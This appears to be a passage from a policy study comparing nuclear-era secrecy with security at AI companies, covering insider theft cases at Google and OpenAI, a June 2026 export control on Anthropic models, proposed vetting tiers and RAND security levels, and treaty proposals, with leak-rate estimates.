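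Urenco's arrangement was more complicated than the American one, in which a single government cleared the contractors' workers and set the rules at each site. A warning from Veerman had to pass through his manager, FDO, its parent company and the Dutch authorities before it reached the other governments. If, for illustration, each of the four had an 80% chance of passing it on, the warning would get through about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Every additional subcontractor or partner adds another place where a warning can stop.

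Unlike a dismissed American reactor engineer, Khan also had another employer to go to. Pakistan wanted his skills and could give him a laboratory and a budget. A monopoly on nuclear work in one country gives little protection against an employee whom another government is eager to hire.

### Payroll, plant, customer or material

The cases differ enough to give a rough idea of what made private employers cooperate.

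| Case | Who funded the work | Who owned the workplace | What the government could use as leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime contractors | Government | Government | Clearances, sole customer, control of the material | Most workers never learned the purpose, but spies still got in |
| Centrifuge companies, 1960s | Private firms | Private firms | Permits and control of enrichment | Four firms stopped when the AEC asked |
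| KMS Fusion | Private investors | The company | Permission to continue, threat of prosecution | The company accepted controls after a dispute |
| SILEX | Private firms | Private firms | Access to the American market and uranium | The owners agreed |
| FDO | Work for Urenco | The company | Joint security rules, poorly monitored | Centrifuge information reached Pakistan |

Whether the government paid the workers mattered least. The centrifuge companies, KMS and the owners of SILEX all accepted secrecy, though their workers weren't government employees and none of them relied mainly on government money. Government ownership of the workplace made it easier to post guards and enforce compartmentalization, but it wasn't essential to getting a company to cooperate.

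The government had more power when it was the only customer, because a wartime contractor that refused its terms had nobody else to sell to. That power faded as companies found commercial uses for nuclear technology. The government's control over nuclear material and permission to operate lasted longer. In 1969 it still owned the country's huge enrichment plants, and a company that wanted to enter the business eventually had to deal with it.

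This ranking comes from only a few cases and may be biased towards companies that cooperated, because a firm that developed something secret and never told the government would not appear in the table. Control of the material got companies to negotiate but did little to stop information from leaving, and the Dutch case shows that someone still had to guard the drawings.

An AI company's investors resemble the people who financed KMS. They can make good security a condition of their investment, and they have a reason to protect methods that give the company an advantage. But they may also want publicity that attracts more investment, as Siegel did, and they cannot grant security clearances.

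A large AI company has many customers, so none of them is closely equivalent to the AEC. A defence ministry could require clearances for the staff who work on its contract, much as the AEC did. But a company with plenty of other business could turn the contract down, and an employee who disliked the conditions could move to a rival.

Control of the chip supply is the closest AI equivalent to the AEC's control of fissionable material, since few firms can make the most advanced chips and developers need huge numbers of them to train the largest models. But suppliers want to sell chips, so a government would have to use the chip supply to enforce security. The AEC also owned all the fissionable material from the start, whereas many companies and governments already own advanced chips. A researcher who lost one job could therefore find another employer with enough chips to use what they knew.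 Someone who stole model weights would depend even less on a supplier, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

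## AI companies: internal compartments, vetting and the June 2026 export rule

Private investors and customers pay for most of the work at leading AI companies, and the US government has mostly left the companies to organise their own security. They close off parts of their offices, check applicants' backgrounds and monitor staff. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about AI supercomputers, and a former OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial on a charge of secretly recording meetings. In June 2026, the government used export law to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models, and the restriction covered some of the company's own employees.

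### What the companies keep secret

AI companies have several kinds of secret, and an insider would need different access to take each one.

| Secret | Who needs it | How an insider could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The few engineers who store and move the files | Copying the files |
| Algorithmic secrets | Researchers who develop training methods | Remembering them, or copying notes and code |
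| Designs for computing systems | Engineers who build and run the data centres | Copying documents and code |
| Plans, deals and unreleased products | Executives and the staff working on them | Recording meetings or photographing documents |

Model weights are the easiest secret to restrict to a few people, because most employees can use a model, even an unreleased one, while its weights stay on a guarded server where they can't copy them. Training methods and plans spread further because people have to discuss them to do their work.

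Companies also give the public limited access to their models, so a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, without help from any employee. The Manhattan Project didn't have this problem because it didn't give the public access to what it made.

Many of the people who hold these secrets come from abroad. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites the estimate in its legal analysis of the June 2026 episode. The companies' own figures aren't public.

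The 70% figure overstates the share of foreign nationals, because it includes immigrants who have become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad. It also covers only leading researchers. Still, it suggests that the citizenship rule for Q clearances would exclude a substantial part of the research staff.

China matters most here, both as a source of researchers and as a competitor. Just Security cites another count, in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Some of them work in China, so the count doesn't show how many work for American companies.

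### Leaving for a competitor

Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, where an employer can't stop staff from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for some period after leaving. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 it has also been illegal for employers to try to enforce a void agreement, even one signed in another state.

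Employees who leave still have to keep their former employer's trade secrets. Under federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This gives companies a legal reason to compartmentalize, because a company that let everyone see a training method might struggle to persuade a court that the method was a secret. Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret whether or not anyone protects it. Trade-secret law also lets a competitor use a method it discovers independently.

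The law works best when an employee takes documents. If a researcher takes only what they remember, the old employer may never learn whether the new one is using it. California's courts have refused to solve this problem by barring people from jobs. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), an appeals court rejected the argument that a company could block a former sales executive from working for a rival on the grounds that he would inevitably use its secrets there.

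Even modest turnover spreads a lot of knowledge under these rules. If a company keeps 1,000 researchers on staff and 15% leave each year, the formula used for Oak Ridge gives 450 former researchers after three years (1,000 × 0.15 × 3). Unlike former calutron operators, who had little to tell anyone, these researchers would know at least some of the company's methods. The field moves quickly, though, so some of what they remember would soon be out of date.

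A one-year non-compete would increase the pay an employee loses by being dismissed. Someone who couldn't work in the field for a year might lose four times as much as an engineer who found equal pay at a rival after three months. It would also delay rivals from getting the company's methods. But it would make leaving harder for employees who think the company is behaving dangerously, and such people may be an important check on a secretive company.

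### Closed offices and background checks

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report on how technology companies were trying to protect themselves from foreign spies. OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the newspaper calls "tented spaces", and it puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

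The newspaper's source for each company's arrangements was an unnamed person familiar with its plans. The arrangements are plausible and fairly cheap, but outsiders can't check how consistently the companies apply them. If Meta's researchers can talk freely inside their building, their arrangement resembles a small Los Alamos without the on-site housing or mail censorship.

Some of the companies' security measures are public. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, which looks for signs that an authorised person may be stealing or leaking. It has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National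 Security Agency.

Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit people, but they can't give a company access to the FBI's files. A company's claim that its vetting is strict is weak evidence, since no company would call its vetting lax.

Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It added that foreign states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. The warning about false applicants deserves more weight than the hypothetical risks in such filings, because Anthropic reported it as something that had already happened. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

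Checks that rely on records are particularly weak against false identities. If an applicant uses a real person's name and history, searches for criminal convictions and university degrees may find nothing wrong. A government investigator who showed the applicant's photograph to that person's old neighbours would be more likely to notice. Companies that hire remote workers face a greater risk, because those workers may never have to appear in person.

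### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding came to the United States from China in 2010 to study for a master's degree, and Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, his job gave him access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centres. Starting in May 2022, he spent almost a year copying files to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together and a custom networking component.

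Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he took more than 500 files, whereas the revised indictment alleged more than 1,000. He downloaded the stolen material onto his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up in China. In 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large AI models. A Zhisuan document mentioned the company's experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google identity card to make it look as though he was in the office. A badge reader can't detect this unless a guard or camera also checks who is holding the card.

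In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding intended his actions to benefit the Chinese government or knew that they would. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme until later in 2023, when he told it that his product would help China match international computing capabilities.

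Prosecutors might have had an easier case under a law like the Atomic Energy Act. For its ten-year offence, they would have needed to show only that Ding had reason to believe he was helping a foreign nation. His lawyers could still have argued that helping a private Chinese company isn't the same as helping China.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He called the theft "systematic" and "brazen", and said the usual range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect its seriousness. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over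 trade secret theft* (2026).

Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison and each economic espionage count up to fifteen, according to the US Department of Justice. Illegally recording conversations carries up to five years, but passing on nuclear weapons secrets with intent to harm the country can bring life imprisonment. Ding's sentence is a better guide than these maximums to what a thief might expect. An engineer who hopes to found a valuable company might well accept a modest chance of a year in prison.

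Vetting at hiring is unlikely to have stopped Ding, because he started copying files about three years after he joined. Monitoring uploads might have stopped him, since he moved the files from Google's network to an account on Google's own cloud service. A need-to-know rule might have reduced how much he could copy, but he worked on the systems involved and would still have had legitimate access to some of the material.

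### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper to hide it. On 9 October FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

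The criminal complaint, described in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, relies heavily on security footage. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. OpenAI then added a camera to the room, which allegedly filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identification.

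National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the engineer allegedly used an internal productivity tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and executives' locations. Investigators also connected him to a chatbot account, linked to his wife, that contained questions about building and hiding recording equipment.

During the Manhattan Project, somebody who wanted to know about meetings at another site had to find a person willing to tell them. An internal AI assistant with access to a company's calendars, messages and documents creates a new problem for compartmentalization, because it can combine in seconds information the company had kept separate. The company can reduce the danger by letting the assistant read only what the person asking is allowed to see. The assistant can also help the company by keeping a record of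 every question, and such records became part of the evidence against Alfozan.

Prosecutors made broader claims in November, saying that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. He had allegedly recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government, and photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company.

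Investigators believe Alfozan planted the recorder in the conference room around 28 September, two days before staff found it. If he recorded meetings over three weeks, he must have used that device or another one earlier without anyone noticing.

The evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia is disputed. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project and told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers say he was trying to become a US citizen and had a citizenship interview on 6 November. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive.

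A grand jury indicted him on 27 October on one count of illegally intercepting conversations, the only charge so far, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Days later one of the prosecutors said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though he could have had the material without stealing it.

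Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. On 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). The next day prosecutors asked for Alfozan's return to custody. A hearing on that request was due on 3 December (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026), though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

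OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, that may be partly because the company protected its files better than its meeting rooms. Researchers can reveal an algorithmic secret in conversation without anyone accessing a protected file. OpenAI's turnstiles and separate meeting areas address this danger, but they only work if the company also checks the rooms.

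### Eighteen days in June

Export law lets the US government control who sees a company's technology. If an employer in the United States gives a foreign national access to controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Aircraft manufacturers, chip companies and universities have dealt with the rule for decades.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any other country or to give any foreign person access to them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all of them. It also blocked its own foreign staff from using the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access.

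One reasonable argument for worrying about foreign staff in particular is that employees often use versions of a model that are more capable and less restricted than the public one. Just Security points out that testing whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon might reveal dangerous information to the tester. A foreign agent running such tests could learn a great deal without stealing any files.

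But the June rule was a poor way to deal with that danger. It stopped foreign employees from using two finished models, but they still knew how Anthropic had built those models. If the rule had lasted, some of them would probably have left for other jobs, perhaps abroad, and taken that knowledge with them. The rule also cut off American customers, who were not its target.

The rule would probably not have covered Ding or Alfozan either, because US export rules generally don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he began copying files. Alfozan had a US citizenship interview scheduled, and applicants for citizenship normally have to be permanent residents already.

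Applying for licences would have been slow. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work while officials decide. A company with 300 foreign staff who needed access would have to make 300 applications. Holmes & Narver put more workers than that, 430, through the Q clearance process in 1950, but an AI company might have to apply again each time the government controlled a new model.

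The government imposed the June rule without paying for the models or employing anyone who worked on them, much as the AEC had controlled private centrifuge research in the 1960s. The companies complied in both cases. But hardly anybody outside the industry used the technology the AEC restricted, whereas Anthropic was already selling its models, so the June rule disrupted its customers' work as well as its own.

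Similar controls could return, because the June settlement covered only those two models. The Information, a technology news outlet cited by Just Security, reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American AI companies from using the most advanced models. The idea was left out of a June executive order only after the companies objected.

### An offer of help with vetting

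A week before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump had taken a more cooperative approach in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates it to 5 June. It is mainly about the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but one paragraph tells officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect their most advanced technology. The help may include:

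- sharing intelligence about threats;
- carrying out practice attacks on the companies' AI systems;
- assisting with personnel vetting;
- improving the security of data centres.

The memorandum gave the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop these partnerships. The deadline fell on 3 October, three days after OpenAI staff found the recorder.

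The word "willing" means a company can refuse. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but those policies are mostly about buying good AI systems quickly and making sure no supplier can switch them off. The AEC made vetting a condition of its contracts, but the memorandum has no such requirement for AI companies' researchers.

When prosecutors charged Alfozan in October, the Justice Department said the case supported a presidential national security memorandum on protecting American advances in superintelligence. This memorandum seems to be separate from NSPM-11, since the word "superintelligence" doesn't appear in NSPM-11. The charge didn't depend on either memorandum, because secretly recording other people's conversations is an ordinary crime.

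Government help could solve some problems that companies can't solve themselves. A company that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant in California has to tell the applicant the investigation's nature and scope, get their written permission and let them have a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. An investigator who suspects that an applicant is working for a foreign intelligence service won't want to show that applicant the evidence.

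Just Security suggests that the government could withhold such information from the company and give it only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources, but it could be very unfair. Someone with a contested Q clearance can ask for a hearing, but an AI researcher might be turned down for a job without ever learning that the government had advised against them. Applicants should have some way to appeal a recommendation that can end their careers, even if they can't see all the evidence.

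The amount of vetting would depend on the job. Just Security proposes three levels:

- **Most employees:** the company checks their immigration status and looks for their names on government lists of restricted people.
- **People who use unreleased models or run tests for dangerous abilities:** the company also looks at their travel, business interests and contacts in countries of concern.
- **The few who could copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards:** the company adds a detailed questionnaire, continuous monitoring and checks for problems such as debt.

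The AEC graded its contractors' jobs in a similar way. For AI companies, the vetting would be part of a technology control plan, the set of procedures that firms in other industries use to manage deemed exports. These plans also cover physical security, computer security and training. For AI, Just Security recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because file-access logs won't show information a model generated on request.

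The proposal could place researchers who develop training methods in the middle group, or even the lowest one, if they don't handle the weights or run dangerous tests, even though they know the algorithmic secrets. Ranking people by which files and models they can access will tend to underestimate what they know.

Just Security argues that a person's contacts and conduct should matter more than their nationality. US export rules for military technology already take this approach in part, by allowing some transfers to foreign employees if the employer checks their contacts with certain countries. Such a check might have raised questions about Alfozan, who was the only Saudi employee at OpenAI and well known in Saudi technology circles. The Saudi communications minister attended a discussion that he hosted in September.

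But many innocent people have similar contacts, so if spies are rare, nearly everyone this check flags will be innocent, as with the polygraph. The check might be acceptable as grounds for reviewing someone's travel and outside jobs, but it would be a terrible basis for dismissing them.

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, but two cases, one of them unproven, can't show whether foreign employees are the main danger. The Los Alamos spies included three Americans. If half of a company's staff were foreign nationals and they were no more likely to steal than anyone else, two random cases would both involve foreigners a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Investigators may also look harder at foreigners.

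## Proposals to put AI development under nuclear-style secrecy

AI companies already isolate some of their research staff and check applicants' backgrounds. Since 2023, researchers have proposed much stronger controls, many borrowed from nuclear weapons programmes. The proposals range from a security standard that companies could adopt themselves to a treaty that would ban some AI research worldwide.

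### Five levels of security

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels by the attackers each one should stop:

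1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal gangs, and insiders such as disgruntled employees;
4. the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies;
5. the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

A RAND newsletter listed steps that companies could take immediately, including reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights. This reduction lowers *N* in the leak model.

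It's much harder to lower *N* for algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the five levels to cover these secrets. The twenty experts consulted for the paper worried most about human contact, such as an employee who says too much at a conference, so it makes compartmentalization the central principle. At level 3, a company would set up formal compartments with code names and separate confidentiality agreements.

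Level 4 would require employees to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review and work remotely only from approved places. They would also have to take holidays, so that whoever covered for them might notice something wrong. Los Alamos imposed comparable restrictions, but it had the Army to enforce them.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and want companies to be able to meet them by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Companies would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections and physically limit how fast data could leave the most secure part.

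A limit on how fast data can be copied out protects model weights very well but does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 231 days. Copying out a five-kilobyte description of a training method would take a twentieth of a second.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for staff. Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they would have to work in pairs. The system is meant to come as close to government clearances as a private company can. The draft leaves open whether that would be enough, and at level 5 it probably wouldn't be without access to government intelligence files.

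AI companies have only partly adopted these measures. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached level 3. One developer has promised measures based on RAND's advice, including internal compartments, once it sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that promise a score of zero for measurable security thresholds. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the level 5 draft, but this doesn't commit either company to following it.

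### From a government project to a treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that private companies could not keep the most powerful AI safe from Chinese spies. He expected the US government to be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. The companies would take part, perhaps through something like a defence contract. DuPont's work at Hanford is a fairly close precedent, because the government controlled security there while DuPont employed the staff.

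Belfield thinks a complete government takeover of the AI companies is unlikely. Buying them could cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modelled on the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run physical, computer and personnel security. He considers this less secure than a purely national project but more secure than private development.

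Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and do all the work in one isolated facility, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore. The consortium would compartmentalize its scientists' work, and officials would check their backgrounds and monitor their private lives. Anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison. People who left could not work on similar projects elsewhere, a restriction that California doesn't let ordinary employers impose.

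Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that a motivated organisation can keep secrets. This is a poor example because most of those workers never learned what they were making, and several of those who did know told the Soviet Union. The consortium's staff would be comparable to the workers who knew.

A different approach is to stop the research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs, put large groups of AI chips under inspection and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. They cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for controlling research wherever it happens.

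Governments would try to prevent anyone from doing secret work, rather than clear a few people to do it. They would interview researchers, track where former researchers worked and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Rivals would have to show each other more than they do now, and Scher and colleagues accept that the inspections could leak sensitive information.

Small experiments would be the hardest to police. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two major models, which found that developers had produced about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

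| Proposal | Who would face vetting | Who would employ them | Where they would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Staff with sensitive access, in five tiers | AI companies | Secure company offices and data centres |
| Aschenbrenner | A few hundred core researchers | Probably the companies, under government direction | A secure site |
| Belfield | Project staff, vetted by US agencies | Probably the partner companies | Sites in the United States |
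| Hausenloy and colleagues | All the consortium's scientists | The consortium | One isolated facility |
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody needs a clearance, but governments track people with relevant skills | Their existing employers | Existing workplaces, some with auditors |

### What secrecy would cost

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argue in a 2021 study that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to think through decisions, and that it destroys the trust rivals need to cooperate (in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). One of their cases is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Support for it faded partly because of excessive secrecy, although the growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union would have been a serious obstacle anyway.

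Belfield makes a similar point about the "bomber gap" and "missile gap", two Cold War scares in which Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Secrecy made it harder to check the facts. He proposes a culture of internal debate, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight, since only a handful of legislators knew what they were funding. An AI project would be harder to hide because it would need enormous data centres and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, so Congress would at least know that it existed. But its members might still be unable to understand and question the secret technical decisions.

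Secrecy would also drive away researchers, including many from abroad. Belfield expects levels 4 and 5 to hurt recruitment and slow research. Many government sites require citizenship and turn away people with close relatives in hostile countries. Staff may have to answer questions about their sex lives and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. American companies generally can't reject non-citizens unless the government requires it, so a government mandate could exclude more foreign researchers.

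A researcher who leaves for a rival country shrinks one workforce and enlarges the other. If two countries each have 1,000 researchers and 200 move from one to the other, the second ends up with 50% more than the first (1,200 against 800). The 200 also take what they remember with them. Belfield's partnership could reduce the loss by giving security clearances to citizens of allied countries, but it would still exclude most Chinese researchers. An international consortium could recruit more widely, though Hausenloy and colleagues concede that security might force it to be selective.

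Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to learn about dangerous behaviour. An employee who faces prison for revealing secrets may say nothing about a failed safety test. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose cancelling any contract that stops people from reporting treaty violations and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

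These protections would work best if whistleblowers could report to someone outside the project. A secret national project would probably let them report only to people with clearances, many of whom might have a stake in its success. Frits Veerman warned managers about A. Q. Khan, but they had commercial reasons not to listen.

### How long could secrecy hold a lead?

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that secrecy would give the leading AI developer much of a lead. In a 2022 study that Hatz also reviews, he notes that Soviet spies got key ideas even from Los Alamos, and he expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate under similar security. He concludes that developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because with rivals close behind they would have hardly any time for it.

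Ord is probably right about that plan, but secrecy can be useful even if it leaks. The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after the United States, and spying probably saved it only one to two years.

The gap in AI looks far smaller. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) about four months behind the best closed ones. It's tempting to conclude that AI secrets last a twelfth as long as nuclear ones. But the two lags measure different things:

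- **The Soviet lag** is the time one country took to reach a fixed goal. It had to find uranium and build reactors as well as learn how to design a bomb.
- **The open-weight lag** is the time before the public can download a model about as good as an earlier closed one. The developers of open models already have chips, and they can learn from published research and from the answers of closed models. They needn't have stolen anything.

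The open-weight lag could also understate or overstate a country's lead, because a company may have an unreleased model well ahead of its public one, and a foreign rival may be keeping its own best model private. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Leaks also affect the two technologies differently. A country can design a bomb while it produces the plutonium, which is why the stolen design may have saved the Soviet Union little time. An AI developer that already has chips must first discover a method and then train a model with it, so the times add up:

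rival's delay = time to discover the method + time to train the model

Suppose a rival needs nine months to work out the leader's method and three months to train a model with it. If the method leaks after one month, the leader's lead shrinks from twelve months to four. If the model's weights leak, the rival doesn't need to do the training either.

Some methods are worth much more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A method that cuts this requirement by a factor of *f* is therefore worth roughly:

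8 × log₂(*f*) months of ordinary progress

A method that halves the computing requirement is worth eight months of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, which makes it worth almost two years (8 × log₂ 7.2 ≈ 23 months). But a rival without a method that halves the requirement could compensate by using twice as many chips, so secrecy protects a lead better when rivals are short of chips.

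These figures make some warnings about theft look exaggerated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, but that can't happen if the leader is only four to six months ahead. The claim could become true if a country used secrecy or a large advantage in chips to build a longer lead.

Secrets also tend to leak sooner when more people know them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If all of them knew the same secret, the illustrative leak rate of 0.1% per person a year would produce about five leaks a year, with the first after about two and a half months on average. A far smaller group may be essential to the work. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading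 model. A group of 150 would have about an 86% chance of going a year without a leak, but Luan was counting people who could lead such work, and many others would have to know the methods to carry it out.

### Could automation make the knowing group small again?

AI systems might take over enough research that a company could limit its secrets to a few people. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic measured this share itself, using its own models to rate the work, and outsiders have no independent figure to compare it with.

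The 26% is a share of the work, not of the staff. To see what it could mean for secrecy, suppose AI does a fraction *a* of the research that once took 5,000 people, and the company keeps only the people it needs for the rest. It would then have 5,000 × (1 − *a*) people doing research.

| Share of work done by AI | People still needed | Chance of no human leak in a year, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
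| 0% | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 26% | 3,700 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 500 | 61% |
| 98% | 100 | 90% |

Even if the 26% applied to all 5,000 people, it would barely help. Most of the benefit comes only when AI does nearly everything. Companies may also prefer to keep their staff and do more research, in which case *N* wouldn't fall at all. And the remaining people might each know more than before, because supervising many AI systems could require knowledge from several compartments.

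Some good arguments suggest that automation would help. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company close to full automation to be the main user of level 5 security. Such a company would get more of its value from internal research and less from selling access to customers, so it could afford to keep its best model disconnected. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. A company can record everything an AI system writes without having to consider whether it is invading anyone's privacy.

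Scher also gives the main argument on the other side. Unlike human researchers such as Klaus Fuchs, AI systems are trivial to copy. They are also harder to detect, especially if they can run on ordinary computers. Once a model can do AI research, anyone who steals its weights also gets a research staff that may be able to rediscover many of the company's algorithmic secrets.

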